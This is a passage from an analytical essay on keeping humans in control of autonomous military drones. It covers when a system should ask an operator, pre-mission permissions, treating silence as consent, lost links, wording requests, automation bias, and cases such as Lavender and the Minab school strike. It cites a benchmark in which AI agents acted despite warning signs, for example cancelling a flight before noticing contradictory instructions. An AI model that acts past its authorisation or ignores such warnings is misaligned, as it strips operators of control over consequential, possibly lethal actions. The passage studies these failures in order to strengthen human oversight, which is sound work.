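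*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of office-style tasks. Each pair has two nearly identical versions of a task, one where the agent should act and one where it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the action tasks and 61.8% of the report tasks, so L in the formula had little effect on their decisions. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

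Newer models may do better on these tests, none of which involved a drone, but the results are still a strong reason not to let the model set L. The designer can instead assign a loss to each type of action in ordinary software, which then determines whether to send a question. Likewise, p should come from trials in conditions like the valley's rather than from the model's self-assessment.

### Whether a sum should decide about force

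Even with a perfect estimate of p, many people would object to letting a calculation decide anything about the use of force. In the farmyard case, for example, a mistake could kill a family. If the designer therefore sets L at 10,000 and keeps the other values used for drone 4, the threshold falls to about 0.025%, or one in 4,000, so the drone would nearly always ask.

But rejecting a real launcher could also get people killed. If the designer also sets G at 10,000, the threshold rises to 5.9%. Drone 2's 5% chance of being wrong is below that, so it would send the farmyard's position to the battery without asking. Whether anybody looks at the farm then depends on how an engineer weighed one group of possible victims against another, perhaps years earlier, in a judgement the operator can't see.

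Some critics object to the weighing itself, however accurate the estimates are. They think a person should decide whether to use force because the decision needs a judgement about the particular people involved, which an average over many cases can't replace.

The usual reply is to use fixed rules for the questions the system must always ask, and the calculation for the rest. Drone 2 always asks before sending a position to a battery, while drone 4 asks about its camera only if the calculation favours asking. Scerri and colleagues added similar rules to the meeting software after its users wanted more say. Users could forbid certain actions or require the assistant to hand over certain decisions, whatever the calculation favoured.

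A fixed rule to always ask also makes sense for someone who accepts the arithmetic, if the threshold is far below any error rate that anyone can measure. To show with reasonable confidence that drone 2 is wrong less than once in 4,000 reports, a tester would need about 12,000 error-free trials in conditions like the valley's, and nobody is likely to have that many.

The reply can be disputed from both sides. Someone who judges policies only by their results can object that a real launcher may escape while drone 2 waits. Missile defence may leave no time to ask, so the fixed rule there has to be a limit set in advance, and whoever sets it has to weigh the same losses.

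The stricter objection is that "the rest" includes decisions that shape the use of force. If a calculation picks which three of forty shapes the operator sees, the operator won't be asked about the other thirty-seven. People who want human control over each attack would probably put that selection on the fixed list, while governments that accept limits set beforehand may see no need to.

Even when a fixed rule makes the system ask, an overloaded operator who catches 30% of errors will let most bad reports through. The calculation therefore matters for the questions on the fixed list too, because the system can use it to hold back enough other questions to give the operator time to look at the farmyard.

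## Setting limits before a mission, and what happens when they are reached

An operator can answer some questions before takeoff. If an officer decides in the morning that drone 5 may fly low over parked vehicles, the drone doesn't need to ask for permission at 14:20, when the operator is looking for drone 7. Decisions like this make up the mission limits, which are the area, time, types of target and kinds of action that somebody authorises before a mission. Outside these limits, the system must stop or ask.

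### What a permission has to specify

A usable permission sets five kinds of limit, and the drone needs a way to detect when it reaches each one. "Fly low where necessary" would be too vague because it doesn't specify how low drone 5 may fly or when. The values below are invented.

| Limit | Drone 5's permission to fly low | How the drone detects the limit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | North of the river, inside the search boundary | Satellite navigation | False signals shift its apparent position |
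| Time | No new descent after 15:00 | Its clock | The situation changes before 15:00 |
| Type of object | Parked military vehicles | Image recognition | It takes a tractor for an army truck |
| Number of actions | Three descents | It counts them | If all eight drones share the three, they need a link to keep count |
| Events that end the permission | Low fuel, or friendly helicopters entering the valley | Its fuel gauge, or a message | The message never arrives |

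A short expiry time on a permission gives some protection when a message fails to reach the drone. Suppose helicopter crews give 20 minutes' notice, and the permission lapses after 15 minutes unless the ground station renews it. If the link fails, the permission will run out before any helicopter the drone hasn't heard about can arrive.

Limits on the type of target work best when the target gives off a distinctive signal. Israel's Harpy drone, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar emitters. A radar signal is much easier to recognise than a launcher under a tarpaulin, but it doesn't show who is near the radar.

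Besides these five limits, Devitt's advance control directives would record the terrain and weather in which the machine is known to work, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, who is responsible for each function, and what to do with a damaged machine. Devitt also wants them to cover inaction. For example, an uncrewed vessel might pass a stranded boat that it could help only by revealing its position. A sailor would recognise the dilemma even if the orders didn't mention it, but the machine needs instructions beforehand.

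A directive for a machine must set out many more options than an order to a person, so it may become too long for a busy commander to read properly. Devitt proposes that the officer who signs it know the system intimately, and that senior leaders receive a summary of the main decision points. This is probably unavoidable, but it makes whoever writes the summary very important.

The limits for a mission must also fall within the limits officials approved for the weapon. The Department of Defense's directive requires a new senior review of a modified autonomous weapon if its intended targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier approval.

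### Weapons control status

Armed forces have long given people permission in advance. Air defence crews, for example, work under a weapons control status, which a commander sets for a particular area and time. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), a manual on short-range air defence, defines three:

- **Weapons hold:** crews fire only in self-defence or on a proper order.
- **Weapons tight:** crews fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
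- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

An unidentified aircraft is off limits under weapons tight but a permitted target under weapons free. This distinction works well for a machine because it makes the commander decide how the machine should treat objects it can't identify. Under an equivalent of weapons tight, drone 2 would propose as targets only objects it had identified as launchers. Under weapons free, it would propose everything it hadn't identified as harmless, which could include the irrigation pipes.

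Identification relies more on judgement, partly because both sides may fly the same model of aircraft. Crews combine what they see and what their electronics detect with an aircraft's height, heading and timing. The law of war still applies under weapons free, so a crew that recognises an airliner has to let it pass. Software would do the same only if somebody had prepared it to recognise airliners.

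The self-defence exception is also hard to apply to drones. Crews under weapons hold may fire to save their own lives, but a drone has no crew, so somebody must decide whether it may use force to protect itself. Devitt points out that it may be worth losing a small drone to get pictures of the enemy.

The manual also distinguishes two orders to stop. After "cease fire", a crew stops firing at the target but may let missiles already in flight continue. After "hold fire", it must also stop those missiles if it can. The cancel button for drone 2's report needs the same distinction. Otherwise the operator may think "cancelled" means nothing will land on the farm, when it only means the battery will fire no more shells.

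### Control of close air support

In close air support, aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, usually directed by a controller on the ground. US doctrine has three types of control. Under type 1, the controller clears each attack and must see both the aircraft and the target. Under type 2, the controller still clears each attack but can't see the aircraft, the target or both. Under type 3, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch*, the controller gives an aircraft blanket clearance to attack within a specified area and period, so the pilot needn't check in before each weapon release.

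Type 3 is the closest to a machine's mission limits. Pilots often worked under it in the main combat phase of the Iraq war, but it later became very rare there. An instructor told the magazine that controllers wanted more control in densely populated places. The boundaries and time limit are easy to give a machine, but the pilot's discretion isn't. If a wedding party comes down the road, a pilot with blanket clearance can decline to attack without a rule about weddings.

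Controllers can also ask for too much control. Brady (2020), a military officer, describes a case based on a real strike in the campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew found an enemy convoy 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops, but controllers hundreds of kilometres away still used type 2 control, clearing each attack by satellite radio. Brady is right that this did nothing to prevent friendly fire, though it might have helped to protect civilians if the controllers could see or learn something that the aircrew couldn't.

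The U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) calls for commanders to keep reassessing the risk when they choose a type of control, based on factors such as the weather, the reliability of communications and how close friendly troops are. If a weapon would land close enough to give friendly troops more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of incapacitation, the commander must accept the risk by passing their initials to the aircraft.

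The requirement for an officer's initials would be easy to copy in an autonomous system. The ground station could be programmed not to forward any target within a set distance of a house until a named officer had entered their initials. Software can measure the distance, while the officer judges whether the attack is worth the risk.

Clearance to attack can sometimes be withdrawn after launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the main US doctrine on close air support, discusses aborting an attack at that stage, which some guided weapons allow.

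### Command by negation and events to report at once

The US Navy uses command by negation, in which a subordinate acts without waiting for approval, keeps the senior commander informed, and stops if the commander objects. This suits ships that are far apart and may have only seconds to respond to a missile. It depends on officers having shared training and doctrine. The Navy Warfare Development Command (2001) quotes a naval officer named Knox, who wrote in 1915 that doctrine should let subordinates act promptly, in line with the commander's intentions, without referring each decision to a superior.

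Under command by negation, a machine either acts and then reports, or announces its plan and gives the commander time to veto it. The reports carry over easily to a machine, but the commander's silence is harder to handle because it counts as agreement and may only mean that the message never arrived. A captain who hears nothing on a jammed radio will probably suspect this, and may know the admiral well enough to guess the answer. A drone needs a rule, such as treating silence as agreement only if the ground station confirms that the message reached the operator's screen. Even then, the operator may not have read it, so relying on silence would be a bad way to handle the farmyard.

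Commanders also list events that subordinates must report at once. The US military calls these the commander's critical information requirements, meaning information the commander needs to make a timely decision. For the valley, the list might include a moving launcher, a lost drone and friendly vehicles inside the search area. A machine can watch for these events without getting tired, if its sensors can detect them.

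A good scout also reports things nobody put on the list, such as every family leaving the village at noon. Devitt would have a machine compare what it senses with the scenarios in its directive and identify any differences. This helps with changes somebody thought to describe, but drone 2 would miss the empty village unless it was already looking for villagers.

### When an approved target group disperses

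A permission can become doubtful even while the drone is within the permitted area and time. In an example from Just Security, a tank formation scatters before the brigade's drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes after reconnaissance spots it, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The drones may find tanks there, but they can't easily determine whether they belonged to the formation.

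Whether the permission still holds depends partly on whether the tanks stayed under observation. If another drone followed every tank without a break, the officer's approval still refers to those particular vehicles, even though they have moved. Otherwise, the drones are searching for a type of vehicle, which doesn't count as a specific target group under US policy. Neither keeping the drones inside the original search area nor capping the number of attacks at the size of the formation would fix this, because the tanks they found could still be different ones.

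Unbroken tracking may not be enough either. Suppose an officer approves an attack on three launchers in an open field, and one of them then drives into the farmyard. It is the same launcher, but the officer assessed the danger to civilians only in the field. The reason for the attack can also disappear. If the brigade wanted to stop the tanks from reaching a bridge, it may no longer want to attack them once they have turned back.

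The drones have three options:

- **Stop.** This protects anyone near the tanks, but the tanks may attack later, and the drones may not have enough fuel to get home.
- **Ask again.** This is the best option if the link works and there is time. The operator should see each tank and its current surroundings, because the question is which tanks to select now, and a button marked "continue" would hide that.
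- **Continue.** This makes most sense in empty country with no friendly tanks, where any tank the drones find is likely to be a lawful target, whichever formation it came from.

The argument for continuing is an argument for having given the drones a different permission. The officer could have approved "any enemy tank in this area until 15:00" from the start, but that would have made the drones an autonomous weapon, which would normally need senior review. The drones shouldn't switch to that permission on their own in flight.

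By default, the system should ask the operator, and stop if no answer comes. To make this clear, the original approval can cover only vehicles that somebody has watched continuously since it was given, and expire for any vehicle that comes within, say, 300 metres of a building.

### When the link fails

A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it has to rely on the instructions it took off with.

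| Behaviour | Main reason for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | It saves the drone, and other aircraft can predict its route | An enemy can send every drone home by jamming, or follow one to its launch site |
| Hold position | The link may recover in a minute or two | The drone burns fuel and is easy to shoot down |
| Continue within its limits | Jamming doesn't stop the mission | Nobody can tell the drone that the situation has changed |
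| Continue with fewer permissions | Useful, low-risk work goes on | Somebody may have misjudged which permissions are low-risk |

Under the US Army's manual, an air defence unit that loses all voice, data and chat links to higher headquarters switches to "autonomous" operations and makes its own decisions under the latest published rules of engagement. That is reasonable for trained soldiers, who can notice when an old rule no longer fits, but it is a poor model for an armed drone, which may follow the old rule anyway.

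The war in Ukraine has strengthened the case for letting a weapon continue its mission after it loses contact with its operator. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the war showed the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by themselves. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target after losing the link. In both cases a person had chosen what to attack, so the weapon's freedom was fairly narrow.

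Russia's V2U appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous weapon, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. That description comes largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and it doesn't establish how often the V2U has used these capabilities.

It can also be hard to establish afterwards what a weapon did while it had no communications link. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. Devitt proposes that a machine record its actions and send the record to its commander once communications resume. This would help to settle such disputes, but only if the machine survives, so it wouldn't work for a weapon that explodes on impact.

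For drone 7, a combination probably works best. It would hold for two minutes in case the link recovered, then go on searching and taking photographs, but without permission to fly low. When its fuel fell to the amount needed to get home with a reserve, it would climb to 300 metres and return.

The instructions must also specify which communication link they mean. If Drone 2 loses contact with its operator but can still reach the artillery battery, it must not send the battery the farmyard's position.

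When drone 7's link returns, its suspended permissions should stay suspended until the operator restores them, because helicopters may have entered the valley in the meantime. Any request it sent before the link failed should also lapse, since the operator would otherwise be answering it based on outdated information.

### Whether authorisation before launch is enough

Horowitz argues that a person can exercise enough judgement before launch. He imagines a missile that uses AI to find its target in an air battle where communications are down. A commander has authorised the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can override it afterwards. Horowitz says the only difference from existing radar-guided missiles is a smarter seeker.

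He makes a similar point about the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can handle. By then, a commander has authorised its use, and the operator has judged that the situation requires it.

Critics reply that circumstances change after launch. This objection is much stronger when more time passes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute of an event that would make the commander withdraw permission. The chance that this has happened is about 2% after a two-minute missile flight, 18% after the 20 minutes in the tank example, and 84% after a three-hour patrol. The rate is invented and real events don't arrive so evenly, but an approval given before launch is better evidence of what the commander wants two minutes later than three hours later.

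Horowitz's case is therefore strong for the missile but weaker for his next example, an autonomous aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers. He is right that the commander who authorised the mission would remain accountable. But that accountability wouldn't prevent a mistaken attack if a ceasefire had begun an hour earlier and no one had informed the aircraft.

Horowitz accepts that the surroundings matter too. He thinks autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that an autonomous tank would probably need much more human oversight because it could meet many different situations and targets.

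Devitt notes that a patient's advance directive carries more weight if the patient has discussed it repeatedly with medical experts, and proposes that commanders likewise rehearse their directives in simulation. A rehearsed permission deserves more trust than one typed just before takeoff, although a simulation includes only the events its designers thought of.

Authorisation before launch can be enough if the permission expires before the situation is likely to change, and if the machine can detect the changes that would matter. A short missile flight over open sea may well meet that standard. An armed drone searching farmland for launchers all afternoon would not, unless someone could still contact it. People who think a person must judge each target would reject the missile too, however short its flight.

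## Writing a request that gets a considered answer

At 14:22, drone 5 reaches the northern boundary of its search area. Its link is working, so it can ask the operator about the vehicles under the trees. The operator last looked at drone 5 twenty minutes ago and will decide mostly from one message, which follows a template a designer wrote long before the mission.

### What a request must contain

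The template needs seven parts:

- **The proposed action, in full.** Olson and Sarter's pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected, so a request to cross the boundary must also mention the descent.
- **What triggered it.** The operator can then check whether the reason still holds.
- **The evidence and its age.** A picture from a minute ago and a list of friendly units from an hour ago look equally current on a screen.
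- **What is uncertain.** This should tell the operator what to check. A bare percentage doesn't.
- **The main alternative.** Without one, saying no can feel like giving up on the task.
- **The time left.** An operator with eight minutes can finish looking for drone 7 first.
- **What happens if nobody answers.** The operator needs to know this before deciding to put the request aside.

A poor request for the boundary crossing might read:

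> DRONE 5: PRIORITY TARGET DETECTED. BOUNDARY DEVIATION REQUIRED. CONFIDENCE 87%. APPROVE / CANCEL

The message describes the vehicles as a target, though nobody has identified them yet. "Required" presents one option as a necessity. The 87% could be the chance that the objects are vehicles or that they are launchers. "Approve" also authorises a descent that the message doesn't mention, and "cancel" could apply to the crossing or the whole search.

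A better one would be:

> **Drone 5: cross the northern boundary and descend?** With no answer by 14:30, it stays inside.
>
> **Action:** Fly 400 m past the boundary, descend from 300 m to 100 m, photograph the vehicles and return. Takes 4 minutes.
>
> **Trigger:** Three warm objects under trees, each about as long as a truck.
>
> **Evidence:** One thermal picture, 40 seconds old. The list of friendly units beyond the boundary is 75 minutes old.
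>
> **Uncertain:** Whether these are military or farm vehicles. Whether anyone is flying or firing there now.
>
> **Alternative:** Look from the eastern ridge, inside the boundary. Takes 7 minutes, and trees may block the view.
>
> **Time left:** 8 minutes. After that, drone 5 won't have enough fuel for the trip.
>
> **Choices:** Cross and descend / Cross at 300 m / Use the ridge / Stay inside

The age of the list is probably the most useful detail, because it gives the operator a reason to call the neighbouring unit before answering. The operator can also accept the crossing and refuse the descent, which the poor request didn't allow. A language model could help with the wording, but the ages, distances and deadline should come directly from ordinary software, because a plausible wrong number would be worse than a missing one.

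The better request takes about half a minute to read, which is reasonable for a boundary crossing but far too long for a detour around rain. Its top line therefore gives the action and the default, so a busy operator can safely leave the rest for later.

Agreement between several sources can also mislead an operator. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

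Matching reports are weaker evidence if the observers all heard the same radio message first. Likewise, if the battery's map shows a launcher at the farm only because drone 2 reported one yesterday, the map doesn't confirm today's picture. A request that lists both the map and the picture should include the source of the map entry.

### What silence should mean

If nobody answers, the system must either carry out its proposal or drop it. The costs from the calculation about drone 4's camera can help to choose between these. On average, carrying out the proposal loses p·L (the chance that it is wrong times the loss if so), and dropping it loses (1 − p)·G, where G is the loss from rejecting a right action. Silence should therefore mean yes only if:

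**p < G / (L + G)**

For drone 4, with L at 100 minutes and G at 10, the limit is about 9%. If the chance that the drone is wrong about its camera is below that limit, it should go home when nobody answers.

The formula assumes that an operator's silence is unrelated to whether the proposal is sound. This is usually about right, because an operator who doesn't answer is probably busy or hasn't seen the message. But the formula gives a terrible result for the farmyard. If a wrong attack and a missed launcher count as equally bad, the limit is 50%, so drone 2 would respond to silence by sending its report to the battery whenever it thought a launcher was more likely than not. The fixed rule that requires drone 2 to ask must also require it to treat silence as a refusal.

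The rule "no answer means no" suits actions that can wait and would be hard to undo, such as crossing the boundary or reporting the farmyard, even though a real launcher might escape.

Treating silence as a yes suits actions that are easy to reverse and those where doing nothing is more dangerous. Suppose drone 8 has six minutes of battery left, is five minutes from home and asks to return. If silence means no and the operator doesn't answer, the drone will soon crash. It would be better for drone 8 to head home and tell the operator, but if a designer insists on a request, silence has to mean yes.

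An enemy can also cause silence by jamming the operator's replies. If the system treats silence as approval, jamming gets every request approved. If it treats silence as refusal, jamming stops the work, which is also a serious problem but doesn't cause the system to fire without the operator's approval.

If the operator hasn't answered, the system can ask someone else before the deadline. For example, it could pass the boundary request to a deputy after four minutes, though it would still need a default in case the deputy didn't answer either. A "still deciding" button could let the operator extend the deadline once, if the drone has enough fuel.

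The log should record a request that nobody answered as "unanswered", not "refused". Otherwise an investigator may think somebody considered the boundary crossing and rejected it. Software that learns from past answers could also mistake a busy operator's silence for a refusal and stop asking about boundaries.

### Evidence on automation bias

An operator may carelessly approve even a well-written request. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as a proposal to report irrigation pipes as a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For instance, an operator might assume that a farmyard is empty because drone 2 hasn't reported any people.

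*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on how people respond to advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

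People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make operators trust it more than they should. But the differences are modest, and because the experiment didn't teach anyone about AI, something else about these people may explain them.

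Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants identified only about 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, the civilians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 9% of trials.

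The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people place about the right amount of trust in such advice.

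That may be true, but the cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their minds. Teaching drone operators to recognise launchers may therefore help as much as teaching them about AI. Neither study put anyone under fire or had them supervise eight drones.

The evidence from more realistic simulations is thinner. Cummings and Mitchell's 12-person experiment, for example, hinted at automation bias but couldn't confirm it.

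Improving the software may make the operator less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently highly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If drone 2 is right 99 times in a row, the operator is probably less likely to catch an error in the hundredth report.

Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Merely making operators refuse more requests would therefore be a poor remedy.

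### Remedies and what they cost in time

**Showing evidence against the proposal** gives the operator something specific to check. Drone 2 might add, "No launch rail visible. Farm machinery stood here last week." Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. The counter-evidence should therefore be short, and the operator should be able to check it in the picture.

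**Asking for the operator's own judgment first** means showing the operator the farmyard picture without drone 2's label and asking what is in it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on an AI. The task was to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Asking first doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In both aircraft experiments, participants also answered first, and some still gave up right answers.

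**Requiring a reason** may make operators look harder if they expect to defend what they write. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This only indirectly supports requiring a typed reason, and a tired operator could type "looks like a launcher" every time. An operator asked to mark the launch rail on the picture would find it harder to respond without looking.

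**Adding a second reviewer** may not help if both reviewers rely on the same automation. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice from the automation or miss events it didn't flag. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent. To make their judgments more independent, the second reviewer of the farmyard should see the picture before seeing drone 2's label or the operator's answer.

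The table gives rough estimates of the time each remedy would add to the farmyard request. They are not measurements.

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the proposal | Moderate for checkable information; weak for explanations alone | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Own judgment first | Moderate, though partly from a task about food | 10 to 20 seconds |
| A reason | Indirect, from studies of accountability | 15 to 30 seconds |
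| A second reviewer | Weak unless the reviewers work separately | 30 to 60 seconds of another person's time, plus the time to find them |

Using all four would add one to two minutes. That delay is usually worthwhile for the farmyard report, but not for drone 6's change of search area. If the designer has to choose, asking for the operator's own judgment and showing the evidence against the proposal seem to help the most for the time they take.

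### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of hurried human review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

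The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect", citing a later newspaper investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They say this only briefly, in a footnote, so it hardly settles the matter. The military's rules don't settle it either, because a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on one.

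If commanders did accept a known error rate, they made an important decision before any analyst opened a file. Better-worded requests to the analysts wouldn't have changed that decision.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults.

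United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by late September, so most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed officials.

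These officials trace the mistake to old data that people had failed to correct and that AI-enabled software then passed on. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, targeting and command software made by the American company Palantir, then processed the site and recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

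Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Neither account establishes that Claude proposed the school as a target.

Human review was faster than in earlier wars. The Los Angeles Times reported that preparing lists of proposed targets once took staff hours, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. We can't tell from that rate how long anyone spent on the school, because many people worked in parallel and began before the war.

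Officials involved in the investigation also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. If so, they made an error of omission by assuming the data was sound because the software hadn't flagged it. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

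But the military's targeting databases contained warnings. Cohen reported, citing unnamed sources, that senior commanders bypassed warnings about badly outdated intelligence for "expediency". According to *Culisele atacului american*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, a senior officer had to approve entries with these warnings before a site could join the strike list. If that is right, someone was shown that the evidence was old, was asked for consent, and gave it. Perhaps the staff who trusted Maven never saw the warnings.

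Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. The Decoder also noted that a separate check on the accuracy of target intelligence is optional, and that it is unclear whether anyone did it.

Albergotti (2026) argued in an earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that more AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures, and even an internet search could have turned up the school. This is compatible with the later accounts, because software that is good at spotting a new wall can still encourage people to stop looking for one themselves.

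The military has since moved in that direction. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Maven can now flag anomalies and inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. Maven still can't correct the military's main databases.

More warnings will help only if people act on them. The 75-minute-old list of friendly units in drone 5's request is like the stale entry for Minab. The ground station could lock the "Cross" buttons until somebody has called the neighbouring unit and updated the list. An officer might need to override the lock in an emergency, but should have to do so one request at a time, and the log should record their name and reason.

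## Showing the current task, the reason for it and the next step

Drone 5's request needs so much text partly because the operator hasn't looked at the drone for twenty minutes. The request could be shorter if a display had kept the operator up to date. Airline pilots have a similar problem with automated cockpits. In the 1980s the researcher Earl Wiener found that pilots most often asked three questions about their automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

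### What pilots missed, and why

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves. An autopilot might hold a chosen rate of descent in one mode and a chosen airspeed in another. Mode awareness is the operator's knowledge of which mode the automation is in and what it will do in that mode.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, investigated how pilots lose this knowledge. They asked 887 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline to describe times when the automation had surprised them, and 135 replied. Pilots who remembered a striking surprise may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

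Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the autopilot was holding a chosen rate of climb or descent when the airspeed drifted out of range, and the autopilot switched modes to protect the aircraft. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically without the crew touching anything. Other reports concerned information that was hard to find. Pilots could read some target speeds and altitudes straight from a panel but had to look for others among the pages of a small display unit.

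The automation can also surprise a crew by doing nothing. One crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they never updated the programmed altitude. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew worked out why, the aircraft was so late in descending that the flight computer took it down at 6,000 feet per minute to catch up.

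Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the aircraft on regular routes. When asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. If left connected, it would have pushed the engines back towards take-off power. Only five pilots could name both mode labels that should appear during the take-off run.

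The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. As a result, two indications disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the main display.

Sarter and Woods describe how a similar lapse contributed to the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. A pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. This also switched the autopilot to a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits in the flight plan. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

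Pilots often miss a change in the automation's mode even when the display highlights it. Boeing's displays briefly drew a green box around each new mode label, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40% of these changes. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, an analysis of 200 incident reports about poor monitoring, found that 47 involved errors about the automation's mode.

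Sarter and Woods blame weak feedback and gaps in the pilots' understanding, which make each other worse. A pilot who can't see what the automation is doing has few chances to discover that they misunderstand it. Some pilots were startled by their own mistakes in the simulator, and one remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this."

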